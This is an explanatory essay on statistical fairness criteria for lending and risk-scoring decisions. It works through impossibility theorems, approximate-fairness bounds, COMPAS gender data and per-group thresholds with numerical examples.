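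Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of equalized odds that a perfect predictor always passes, because such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". This argument is persuasive when the label records a fact such as repayment, but much less so when it records a past manager's hiring decision. Wachter and colleagues add that even an apparently objective label, such as whether a new employee passed probation, may reflect a hostile workplace.

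The harder case is an accurate label that results from injustice, as when prejudiced employers make members of group B more likely to default on loans. Hardt and colleagues' argument shows that a lender who predicts these defaults perfectly has judged each applicant correctly, but it doesn't follow that the lender may ignore why the applicants differ.

### The legal argument and its limits

Wachter and colleagues argue that bias-preserving measures create legal risks in the European Union. EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if the organization has good intentions. A claimant must first present evidence of the disadvantage. The burden of proof then shifts to the organization, which must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate.

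They argue that a bias-preserving measure weakens the organization's position at both stages. At the first stage, a claimant may only need to show that the training data contained disparities, because an accurate model that satisfies such a measure will often reproduce them. At the second stage, a practice doesn't count as necessary if a less harmful alternative would achieve the same aim, and a bias-transforming measure could provide one.

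Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims for *substantive equality*, which requires improving the real opportunities of disadvantaged groups, and not just *formal equality*, which requires applying the same rules to everyone. They therefore recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people in fields with a history of unacceptable inequality. They recommend using both bias-transforming and bias-preserving measures to diagnose problems.

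Both steps of this argument about a hypothetical court case are open to challenge. Historical disparities are only indirect evidence about a particular model, since an imperfect model can narrow them, as the original lender does. The claim about alternatives is also doubtful for lending, because a bank could reply that equal approval rates don't achieve its aim of lending to people who can repay. Wachter and colleagues accept that this aim can be legitimate, and warn that enforcing demographic parity blindly could drive more people in disadvantaged groups into bankruptcy.

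Wachter and colleagues prefer a form of conditional demographic parity, which avoids some of this trouble but lets the developer choose which variables to condition on. They want developers to publish those variables along with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can see the choice and object to it. Equalized odds leaves that choice implicit.

### Trusting the data or assuming that the groups are alike

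Computer scientists have traced much of this disagreement to two incompatible assumptions about data. One, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records place people correctly relative to each other, despite some noise. The other, called "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially alike in the quality that matters, so a large difference between their records is a sign of distortion.

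A university, for example, wants students with academic potential but can only see their grades and test scores, or similar measures. If these reflect potential accurately, treating applicants with similar records alike is fair, and equalizing admission rates across groups could mean passing over stronger applicants. If the groups have equal potential but one attended worse schools, treating similar records alike puts that group at a disadvantage, and equal admission rates correct for it. No single method can guarantee fairness under both assumptions.

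Equalized odds and demographic parity both compare groups, but equalized odds relies on the recorded outcomes, whereas demographic parity makes most sense if the groups are fundamentally alike. Some people also defend "we're all equal" as a moral principle. On this reading, the groups may differ now, but the decision maker should not hold the difference against people who had no control over its causes.

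The two assumptions can both be wrong as factual claims. In the example with the faulty credit bureau, the true repayment rates are 60% and 40%, but the records show 60% and 30%. A lender who trusts the records overestimates the gap by ten percentage points, and one who assumes the groups are alike misses a real gap of twenty. A lender in this position needs better records.

### Different causes behind the same statistics

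Even if the records are correct and everyone accepts repayment as the right standard, an auditor could reach the wrong conclusion, because very different causes can produce identical statistics. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two scenarios. In both, G is an applicant's group, with half of the applicants at G = 1 and half at G = −1, and Y is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default.

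In what may be called the *profiling scenario*, repayment is correlated with the group for reasons that the applicants' finances do not reveal. About 88% of one group and 12% of the other would repay. The lender also has a measure of each person's financial activity, F, which equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The most accurate score is

S = F + G.

This lender adds a point for members of one group and subtracts a point for members of the other. Two people with the same financial activity, F = 0.5, get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment chances of 95% and 27%.

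In the *wealth scenario*, the groups differ in wealth, M, and repayment depends on wealth alone. The probability that someone with wealth M will repay is 1/(1 + e^(−2M)), whichever group they belong to. The most accurate score is simply

S = M.

This lender ignores the group. The applicants with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 now have different chances of a loan because one is richer than the other.

The joint distribution of group, score and outcome is the same in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, the odds of repayment before the lender looks at F are e^(2G). Seeing F multiplies these odds by e^(2F), which gives e^(2(F + G)), or e^(2S). In the wealth scenario, the odds are e^(2M), which is also e^(2S). Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth in each group to match that of F + G, so each group's scores have the same distribution in both scenarios.

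Any measure computed from these three quantities must therefore have the same value for both lenders. Both scores satisfy sufficiency, since people with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group. Both violate separation, because the average score of people who would repay is 2 in one group and 0 in the other. Neither criterion distinguishes the lender that profiles by group from the one that lends based on wealth, even though someone might object only to the first.

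Subtracting G from the score satisfies separation in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, this leaves F, so the lender stops using group membership. In the wealth scenario, it leaves M − G, so a lender that had ignored group membership starts using it to offset differences in wealth. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

More data may not help the auditor tell the two causal stories apart. If wealth always equaled F + G, both stories could fit even a dataset containing every applicant's group, financial activity and wealth. The auditor would also need to know how the data came about. An experiment could help by testing whether giving people more money makes them more likely to repay. Causal criteria such as counterfactual fairness can distinguish between the two lenders, but only if someone supplies or assumes that knowledge.

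## Why the measures cannot all hold at once

In both the profiling and wealth scenarios, the most accurate score satisfied sufficiency and violated separation. A different formula could not have satisfied both, because when two groups have different base rates, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict, except in a few special cases such as approving people by lot or predicting every outcome correctly.

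The proofs use little more than the counts in the lending tables. They all assume that the base rates differ, as in the examples, where 600 of group A's 1,000 applicants would repay and 400 of group B's 1,000 would. Only some also assume that prediction is imperfect, so a perfect predictor would avoid some of the conflicts but not others.

### Equal selection rates with equal error rates

Suppose a lender satisfies separation, so that TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. With base rates p_A and p_B, the earlier formula for the selection rate gives

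group A: TPR × p_A + FPR × (1 − p_A)

group B: TPR × p_B + FPR × (1 − p_B).

Subtracting one from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

Independence requires this gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, p_A − p_B is not zero, so TPR − FPR must be zero. The lender therefore approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and its approvals carry no information about who will repay. Drawing lots or approving everyone would satisfy both criteria.

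This proof applies even when prediction is perfect, and better prediction makes this particular conflict worse. For the original lender, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.6, which is the 12-point gap found earlier. A perfect lender has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its gap is the full 20 points.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example with less similar groups. A bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 200 of whom would. If it preselects 70% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To lower both groups' selection rates to 30% while still preselecting 70% of the repayers in each, it has to preselect 10% of the experienced defaulters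 and 26% of the young ones. Bargh and his coauthors, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, recommend comparing base rates before enforcing equal selection rates, because equal selection rates may force the groups' error rates to differ.

The argument extends to scores. For any score s, let r₁ be the share of repayers who receive it and r₀ the share of defaulters who do. The same subtraction gives (p_A − p_B) × (r₁ − r₀) = 0, so repayers and defaulters must receive every score equally often. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) apply this to a popular research effort to transform people's data so that any model trained on the result will be fair. If the transformed data satisfy both independence and separation, they are useless for predicting the outcome.

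The proof depends on there being only two outcomes, as *Classification* points out. Suppose applicants can repay on time, repay late or default, and the lender approves 80%, 50% and 20% of them respectively in both groups. If these applicants make up 50%, 20% and 30% of group A and 40%, 40% and 20% of group B, the lender approves 56% of each group. Independence and separation then both hold, even though the groups have different repayment outcomes and approval is still informative about repayment.

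### Equal scores with equal meaning

Independence and sufficiency conflict with no exceptions at all. Let f(s) be the share of people with score s who would repay. Sufficiency makes f(s) the same in both groups. Each group's base rate is the average of f(s) over its members:

p_A = sum over all s of (share of group A with score s) × f(s)

p_B = sum over all s of (share of group B with score s) × f(s).

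Independence also makes the shares equal. The two sums then have identical terms, so p_A = p_B, which contradicts the assumption that the base rates differ.

Suppose the lender approves 500 people in each group, and in both groups 80% of those approved and 20% of those refused would repay. Each group would then contain 400 + 100 = 500 repayers, which contradicts the actual figures of 600 in group A and 400 in group B.

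Neither perfect nor uninformative predictions satisfy all the measures at once. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay their loans, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly approves the groups at those different rates, which violates independence. A lender that gives everyone the same score violates sufficiency, because people with that score repay at different rates in the two groups.

### Equal error rates with equal predictive values

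The conflict behind the COMPAS dispute follows from an identity that Chouldechova published. In a group of n people with base rate p, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses.

1. The group has p × n repayers, and the lender approves a share 1 − FNR of them. This gives p × n × (1 − FNR) true positives.
2. A share PPV of all approvals are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. With a PPV of 80%, that is one for every four.
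3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, p × n × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of defaulters, (1 − p) × n.

The result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the right side of the equation differs between them only in p/(1 − p), the odds of repayment. These odds are 1.5 in group A and 0.667 in group B, so the false positive rate in group A must be 2.25 times that in group B.

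For instance, if the predictive value and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group, the lender approves 480 of group A's 600 repayers and 120 of its 400 defaulters, a false positive rate of 30%. In group B, it approves 320 repayers and 80 of the 600 defaulters, a false positive rate of 13.3%. These rates would be the same however the lender chose whom to approve. In the Broward County data, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even if COMPAS had matched the two groups on predictive value and false negative rate, its false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

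The proof needs the assumption of imperfect prediction here because the two sides can also match if the other factors are zero. That happens when the lender approves no defaulters (PPV = 1) or no repayers (FNR = 1). A very cautious lender might approve half of the repayers in each group and none of the defaulters. Its true positive rate is 50%, its false positive rate zero and its positive predictive value 100% in both groups, although it turns away 500 people who would have repaid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only equal base rates and a perfect classifier as exceptions, which omits this lender's case. Matsui Smola and Smola state the exceptions correctly.

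The cautious lender still violates sufficiency, which also requires equal negative predictive values. Among the people it refuses, 43% of group A and 25% of group B would repay. When the base rates differ, only two kinds of decision rule satisfy separation and sufficiency in full: a perfect rule, and an exactly wrong rule that approves every defaulter and no repayer. *Classification* gives a proof that no rule with false positives can satisfy both, but the proof overlooks the exactly wrong rule. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) includes this rule and calls it "maximally error-prone". The exception has no practical value, because a lender with such a rule would have all the information it needed and use it backward.

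### Calibrated scores and average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They combine calibration within groups with two other conditions:

- *Balance for the positive class*: people whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in each group.
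- *Balance for the negative class*: people whose true outcome is negative have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof begins with calibration, which means that if 100 people in a group have a score of 70%, 70 of them would repay. Their scores also add up to 70. The same is true at every score, so the group's total score equals its number of repayers, and its average score equals its base rate, p.

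Now let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. A group's average score is also the weighted average of these two, so in each group

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

x = p × (x + 1 − y).

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and therefore

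(p_A − p_B) × (x + 1 − y) = 0.

With unequal base rates, x + (1 − y) must be zero. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so neither x nor 1 − y can be negative. Their sum can therefore be zero only if both are zero. Every defaulter then has a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

If the original lender calibrates its scores within groups, each applicant's score is the actual repayment rate for approved or refused applicants in their group. In group A, approved applicants score 85.7% and refused applicants 27.3%. In group B, they score 72.7% and 14.3%. Repayers then average 74% in group A and 61% in group B, while defaulters average 39% and 26%. Creditworthy applicants therefore score lower on average in group B than in group A, even though the lender approves them at the same rate in both groups.

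Kleinberg's theorem and Chouldechova's result overlap but differ. Chouldechova's result concerns decisions. It compares error rates and requires only that approvals be equally reliable, so the cautious lender can meet all its conditions. Kleinberg's theorem requires calibration, which also covers the people the lender refuses. No single score for all of them is right for both groups, and if the lender gives each group its own score, repayers in the two groups no longer have the same average score.

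Writers often confuse the theorems because "equalized odds" can mean either separation or the two balance conditions. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, blame such ambiguity for "many instances of misreported and misattributed results". Balance is the weaker requirement. If every repayer in group A scores 70%, while half of those in group B score 50% and half score 90%, the average scores are equal, but a threshold of 60% approves all the repayers in group A and only half of those in group B.

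The theorem also covers separation, because separation implies balance. If a score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, relabeling its values can make it calibrated, as the earlier section on errors explained, without disturbing separation. The relabeled score then meets all three of Kleinberg's conditions, so it must be perfect. Separation and sufficiency therefore conflict for scores with any number of values.

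Stewart and colleagues show that the conflict remains when calibration is weakened to *base rate tracking*, which requires only that average score minus base rate be the same in both groups. A lender whose average score is ten points too high for each group meets this requirement. A group's average score minus its base rate is x − p × (x + 1 − y), and setting this equal in the two groups leads to the same equation as before. They show that the conflict also remains if the ratio of average score to base rate is used instead of the difference.

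The ratio's counterpart for decisions is the number of positive predictions divided by the number of actual positives, which *The Impossibility of "Fairness"* (2017) treats as a third kind of measure, beside error rates and predictive values. Equalizing it across groups would have the lender approve each group in proportion to its number of repayers. The ratio equals TPR + FPR × (1 − p)/p, so when base rates (p) differ, equal error rates produce unequal ratios unless there are no false positives. The original lender approves 93 people for every 100 repayers in group A, and 110 in group B.

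### Human judges and better data

These proofs apply to any procedure that sorts people, with or without a computer, including a loan officer's hunches, a judge's bail decisions, or a judge's decision to overrule a score. They hold whether or not the decision maker knows anyone's group. Kleinberg and colleagues state explicitly that, outside the special cases, someone can reasonably object to any set of risk assessments as biased, whether people or algorithms produce them. Replacing COMPAS with unaided judges would have left the conflict in place and made the error rates harder to calculate.

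More records with the same features would not resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision maker already knows the exact share of positive outcomes for every combination of features, as if it had unlimited records. The decision maker is still uncertain about people who have the same features but may have different outcomes. Only new features that distinguish these people can reduce that uncertainty, and the conflict disappears only when no uncertainty is left. A lender is unlikely to eliminate all uncertainty, since some defaults result from illnesses or layoffs that happen after the loan.

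Correcting the recorded outcomes can change the base rates. If better arrest records showed that two groups reoffended equally often, the theorems would no longer rule out satisfying all the measures at once. The theorems apply to whichever outcome the auditor uses, and they can't be used to determine whether it is the right one.

### Combinations that can hold together

Equal base rates make it possible for any combination of the measures to hold at once. If 500 of the 1,000 people in each group would repay, and the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, then each group has a selection rate of 50% and both predictive values are 80%. But equal base rates don't guarantee that any of the measures will hold. The lender that held group B to a stricter standard failed every test even though its groups had equal base rates.

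When the base rates differ, a lender can still combine parts of the criteria. The table shows three ways to do this in the lending example.

| Equal in both groups | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | What still differs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (50%) and true positive rate (80%) | 480 repayers, 20 defaulters | 320 repayers, 180 defaulters | False positive rate: 5%, 30% |
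| Selection rate (50%) and positive predictive value (70%) | 350 repayers, 150 defaulters | 350 repayers, 150 defaulters | Share of refused applicants who would repay: 50%, 10% |
| Positive predictive value (80%) and false positive rate (10%) | 160 repayers, 40 defaulters | 240 repayers, 60 defaulters | True positive rate: 27%, 60% |

All of these are arithmetically possible, but a lender needs good enough information to achieve them. To approve 480 repayers and only 20 defaulters in group A, it would have to predict repayment much more accurately than the original lender does.

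A calibrated score can likewise satisfy one balance condition. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) prove that calibration is compatible with equalizing one kind of error but not two, and that any method of doing so is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. This can mean discarding most of the information in one group's scores. The original lender's calibrated scores average 74% for repayers in group A and 61% for repayers in group B. The lender can lower the repayers' average in group A by choosing applicants there at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 60%. The scores stay calibrated, since 60% of a random selection would repay. But to bring the repayers' average down to 61%, the lender has to replace the scores of 93% of group A. Defaulters in group A then average 58%, compared with 26% in group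 B, so the gap between defaulters grows from 13 points to 32.

Few people would call this an improvement, since nobody in group B benefits. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) instead proposes collecting different amounts of information about each group. It reports that this also equalizes one error rate while preserving calibration, and that both groups have substantially fewer errors than under randomization.

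Another option is to require calibration of the score but equal error rates for the decisions made from it, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) propose in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. The original lender already meets both requirements. Its scores are calibrated, and applying a single 50% cutoff to them reproduces its decisions, which have equal error rates. This works because, in both groups, the repayment rate is above 50% for approved applicants and below 50% for refused applicants. The conflict remains, since approvals are still less reliable in group B, but a lender can sometimes have both calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates.

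Nielsen and Stewart keep both balance conditions and look for a weaker substitute for calibration. Their criterion, *Spanning*, requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. If the original lender writes "80%" on every approval and "20%" on every refusal, it satisfies separation, and it also satisfies Spanning because the groups' base rates, 60% and 40%, lie between these scores. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that Spanning does little more than rule out scores that are too high or too low for an entire group. In this example, it allows the 80% score even though that score is wrong in both groups.

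Even a set of compatible tests can miss differences between groups. If a lender checks that selection rates are equal at thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, the groups' scores can still differ between those points. More generally, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the data can take infinitely many values, two groups can pass any finite list of such comparisons and still differ in a way that a further comparison would detect, even if their base rates are equal. However, this result covers any difference between the groups' data, and many such differences would not matter to a lender or its applicants.

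### What equal predictive values would cost: men and women in the COMPAS data

COMPAS had nearly equal error rates for men and women, unlike for Black and white defendants. Allen Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness*, an excerpt from his data science textbook, uses the same Broward County records to calculate the thresholds that would equalize predictive values for men and women instead. The first two columns below use ProPublica's cutoff, which counts scores above 4 as higher risk. The last two use separate thresholds of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women.

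| | Men, same cutoff | Women, same cutoff | Men, separate threshold | Women, separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% | 39.1% | 9.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% | 31.0% | 74.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5% | 51.3% | about 61% | about 61% |
| Negative predictive value | 67.0% | 75.7% | about 69% | about 69% |

In these data, 47.3% of the men and 35.7% of the women faced a new charge within two years. With the same cutoff, the program made mistakes about equally often for both sexes, so it would pass the test that ProPublica applied to race. But only about half of the women labeled higher risk were charged again, compared with nearly two thirds of the men.

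Separate thresholds would remove this disadvantage for women but make the error rates very unequal. Among people who were not charged again, the program would label 39% of the men and 9% of the women as higher risk. Among people who were charged again, it would miss 31% of the men and 74% of the women. Downey interpolated between COMPAS scores, which are whole numbers, so no real cutoff would give exactly these rates. The records also contain the surplus of reoffenders described earlier, which probably makes the base rates and positive predictive values too high.

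Chouldechova's identity explains the size of the gap. The odds of a new charge were 1.6 times as high for men as for women, so with equal predictive values, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for men even if the program flagged the same share of reoffenders of each sex. Because the threshold for women is high, the program flags only 26% of female reoffenders, against 69% of male reoffenders, which raises the ratio to more than four. Moving the thresholds cannot bring the ratio back to 1.6 without making the predictive values unequal again. COMPAS ranks defendants about equally well within each sex, so thresholds that flag equal shares of reoffenders also produce nearly equal false positive rates. Downey suggests considering a compromise in which the error rates and the predictive values both differ somewhat between men and women.

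## How much conflict remains when equality need only be approximate

The theorems about exact equality show that groups with different base rates must differ on some measure, but they don't show how large the difference must be. Few auditors insist on perfect equality. Under the four-fifths rule, one group's selection rate can be up to a fifth lower than another's, and many people would accept false positive rates of 20% for one group and 22% for another. If the unavoidable gaps are usually that small, the theorems matter little in practice.

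### What the approximate theorem leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for approximate equality. Suppose a score satisfies calibration and both balance conditions to within a relative error of ε. Then either the groups' base rates lie within f(ε) of each other, or prediction is nearly perfect, in the sense that people with positive outcomes have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε). The proof gives

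f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

The bound f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does, so a score that almost meets all three conditions must come close to one of the two special cases. But it shrinks slowly. An error of 1% gives an f(ε) of about 0.11, and an error of 5% gives about 0.32. The base rates in the lending example differ by 0.2, so at a 5% tolerance they count as approximately equal, and the theorem doesn't constrain the lender's score. The lender may still be unable to meet the conditions, but the bound is too loose to settle the question at the tolerances people use.

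### How quickly the forced gap shrinks

Chouldechova's identity gives exact figures. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same true positive rate (TPR), then

gap in false positive rates = TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (odds in group A − odds in group B),

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a base rate of p. The table assumes a true positive rate of 80% in both groups and gives the gaps in percentage points.

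| Base rates | Gap if PPV is 70% | Gap if PPV is 80% | Gap if PPV is 95% | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 28.6 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 55% and 45% | 13.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 1.49 |
| 52% and 48% | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| 51% and 49% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.08 |

The gap shrinks as predictions improve and roughly in proportion to the difference in base rates, but the ratio in the last column depends only on the base rates. With base rates of 60% and 40% and a predictive value of 95%, the lender approves 6.3% of group A's defaulters and 2.8% of group B's. An auditor who looks only at the difference, 3.5 points, may call it minor, even though a defaulter in group A is more than twice as likely to get a loan. Better predictions would not change that ratio unless they made every approval correct.

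A lender has more options if it may spread small inequalities over several measures. Suppose it approves 450 repayers and 50 defaulters in group A, and 320 repayers and 56 defaulters in group B. The true positive rates are 75% and 80%, the false positive rates 12.5% and 9.3%, and the predictive values 90% and 85.1%. No gap exceeds five points, although the base rates are 20 points apart. But this lender predicts repayment much better than the original one, which approves 20% of defaulters.

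### The case for optimism

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that there is usually enough room of this kind. They begin with three measures: the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d, then the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the requirement is

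4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With a margin of five points, this is 75% when base rates are 20 points apart and 100% when they are ten points apart. These figures have little bearing on the COMPAS dispute because they use accuracy instead of predictive value, and equal accuracy is much easier to combine with equal error rates. For example, the original lender judges 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters correctly in each group, so its accuracy is 80% in both.

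For predictive value, Bell and colleagues found no simple formula, so they counted the combinations of whole-percentage rates that satisfy the identity in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations when they required exact equality, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when they allowed a margin of ten points. With a margin of five points, feasible combinations were plentiful when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and most plentiful when both were near 50%.

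They then used real data from school tests in Ukraine and Portugal, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and a US census survey. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex, race or parents' education. For each pairing, an optimization program searched for a set of people to select, 70% of them true positives, such that both error rates and the predictive value were equal across groups within the margin. It tried different set sizes, from 5% of the sample upward. In 29 of the 32 pairings, at least one size met these conditions.

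Some failures occurred where base rates differed less than in cases that succeeded. On a German test, 27% of rural pupils and 9% of urban pupils were counted as positive, an 18-point difference, and no size worked. For travel time to work, the base rates of racial groups differed by 21 points but were all closer to 50%, and any size from 5% to 55% of the sample worked. For diabetes, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, only sizes from 5% to 10% worked.

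The 29 of 32 result is weaker than it looks. The program had access to everyone's true outcome, which no lender knows when making a decision. Bell and colleagues point out that if a suitable set of people exists, so does a model that selects them, but that model could be just a list of names, and they leave open how to find a usable one. Many of the pairings were also easy, since nine of the 16 in the paper's main results had base rates less than five percentage points apart.

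The test is even easier to pass when few people are selected. Bell and colleagues recommend small selections partly because a calibrated model is more often right about the people it ranks highest, but a fixed margin is also more lenient when all the rates are low. Suppose the lender has money for only 100 loans and gives 70 to group A and 30 to group B, and 70% of the borrowers in each group repay. Among applicants who would repay, it then approves 8.2% in group A and 5.3% in group B. Among those who would default, it approves 5.3% in group A and 1.5% in group B. Both gaps are within five points, yet an applicant who would repay is over one and a half times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

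### Trade-off curves and other limits

Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, ask which combinations of approximate separation and approximate sufficiency a score can achieve. They measure the violation of separation by how strongly score and group are associated among people with the same true outcome, and the violation of sufficiency by how strongly outcome and group are associated among people with the same score. A value of zero means the criterion holds exactly.

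If each person's group can be determined from the data, the best achievable combinations of separation and sufficiency form a convex curve. A developer can therefore compromise between the two instead of giving one up entirely, and the first small departure from either criterion brings the largest improvement in the other. However, the measures are averages over the whole population, so a serious violation in a small group may barely change them.

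If the data do not fully reveal the group, sufficiency itself may be impossible to achieve. Suppose applicants with identical files repay 60% of the time in group A and 40% in group B. A lender that doesn't know the group has to give them the same score, even though their repayment rates differ. Benger and Ligett prove that in some such cases no later adjustment of the score can fix this, which is another argument against simply withholding group membership from a model.

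Other limits apply even to a single measure. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) considers one cost, such as the error rate. If even the best possible rule makes errors for 20% of group B, then equal error rates require an overall error rate of at least 20%, however predictable group A is. *No-Free-Fairness* also argues that learning from limited data creates disparity even when a perfect rule exists. Its bound for this is less convincing because it doesn't rule out equality. The bound shows that the expected ratio of the groups' errors can be at least 1/4 in the worst case, and a ratio of 1 would be perfect equality.

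### Why no finite list of tests is enough

An auditor cannot avoid these choices by running more tests. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that groups whose data differ can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game in which players try to catch every creature.

Under their basic *criterion*, the auditor picks a function of a person's data and checks that its average is the same in each group. Demographic parity is the case in which the function equals 1 for people the model approves and 0 for everyone else. Groups that match on one function may differ on another. If everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 40 and half scores 60, the average scores are equal, but the average squared scores are 2,500 and 2,600. Groups that also match on squares may differ on cubes, and so on.

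The general proof treats the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures the vector's length in one direction, so a finite list covers finitely many directions. If the groups differ but satisfy every criterion on the list, the vector lies in directions that the list doesn't cover, and a criterion in the vector's own direction will detect the difference. A longer list of well-chosen criteria reduces how large the undetected difference can be. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

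The theorem applies widely because it counts almost any function of the data as a criterion, even whether someone applied on a Tuesday. Matsui Smola and Smola call the leftover difference "residual unfairness", which assumes that fairness means having identical data in both groups. Few people who want equal error rates also want identical data. Some finite lists of criteria are also complete for their purpose. For a yes-or-no decision, equal true positive and false positive rates are enough to establish separation. The theorem is best read as a warning that passing a list of tests supports only the claims those tests cover.

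### Hiding the group while keeping the signal

If differences in the data cause the trouble, a developer could try to transform the data so that they no longer reveal the group. The earlier section explained why such data become useless for prediction if they satisfy both independence and separation exactly. Matsui Smola and Smola also work out the approximate case. For a yes-or-no decision, their bound says that in each group

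TPR − FPR ≤ (selection-rate gap + error-rate gap) / base-rate gap,

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The left side measures how well the decision separates repayers from defaulters.

The original lender's approval rate is 60 percentage points higher for repayers than for defaulters. With base rates 20 points apart, the two gaps on the right must add up to at least 12 points, and the lender's selection rates differ by 12. If a regulator allows the two gaps to total at most five points, the lender's approval rate can be at most 25 points higher for repayers than for defaulters. The lender could reach this limit by keeping its decisions for a random 42% of applicants and refusing everyone else, which would leave two thirds of creditworthy applicants without a loan. If base rates were five points apart, the same allowance would not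 limit the difference in approval rates between repayers and defaulters.

Experiments show a similar trade-off. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models on five tabular datasets of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks, and removed group information either overall or only among people with the same outcome. In some tests they increased the difference in base rates by deleting positive cases. The table gives their results for two datasets, with gaps in percentage points. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

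| Data and method | AUC | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, ordinary model | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| Adult income, group removed overall | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Adult income, group removed within each outcome | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch data, ordinary model | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Dutch data, group removed overall | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| Dutch data, group removed within each outcome | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |

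Removing group information overall nearly equalized the selection rates but made the error rates less equal and the predictions less accurate. Removing it within each outcome reduced accuracy far less. Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known methods fail to remove group information as intended, which may explain why earlier studies reported benefits without these drawbacks.

### Separate thresholds for each group

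Developers can also keep the model unchanged and change how they turn its scores into decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, which gives each group its own threshold. To equalize selection rates, the lender lowers the threshold for one group or raises it for the other until the rates match. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender adjusts the thresholds until it approves the same share of repayers in each group.

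Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates must match at once. As the lender lowers the threshold for a group, that group's true positive and false positive rates both rise, tracing a line called an *ROC curve*. If the score is more accurate for group A, A's curve lies above B's, and there may be no pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same useful combination of rates.

Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers in each group, but 10% of defaulters in group A and 20% in group B. To match group B, it could choose a seventh of group A at random, ignore their scores and approve a random 80% of them. The approval rate for A's repayers would stay at 80%, and the rate for its defaulters would rise to 20%. More generally, the lender can use two thresholds, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone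 below the lower one and deciding at random in between. The result can never be better than what the score achieves for the group it predicts worst.

To estimate the cost, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that a loan is profitable when the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The table compares each policy with the most profitable one, which uses a separate threshold for each group and has no fairness requirement.

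| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

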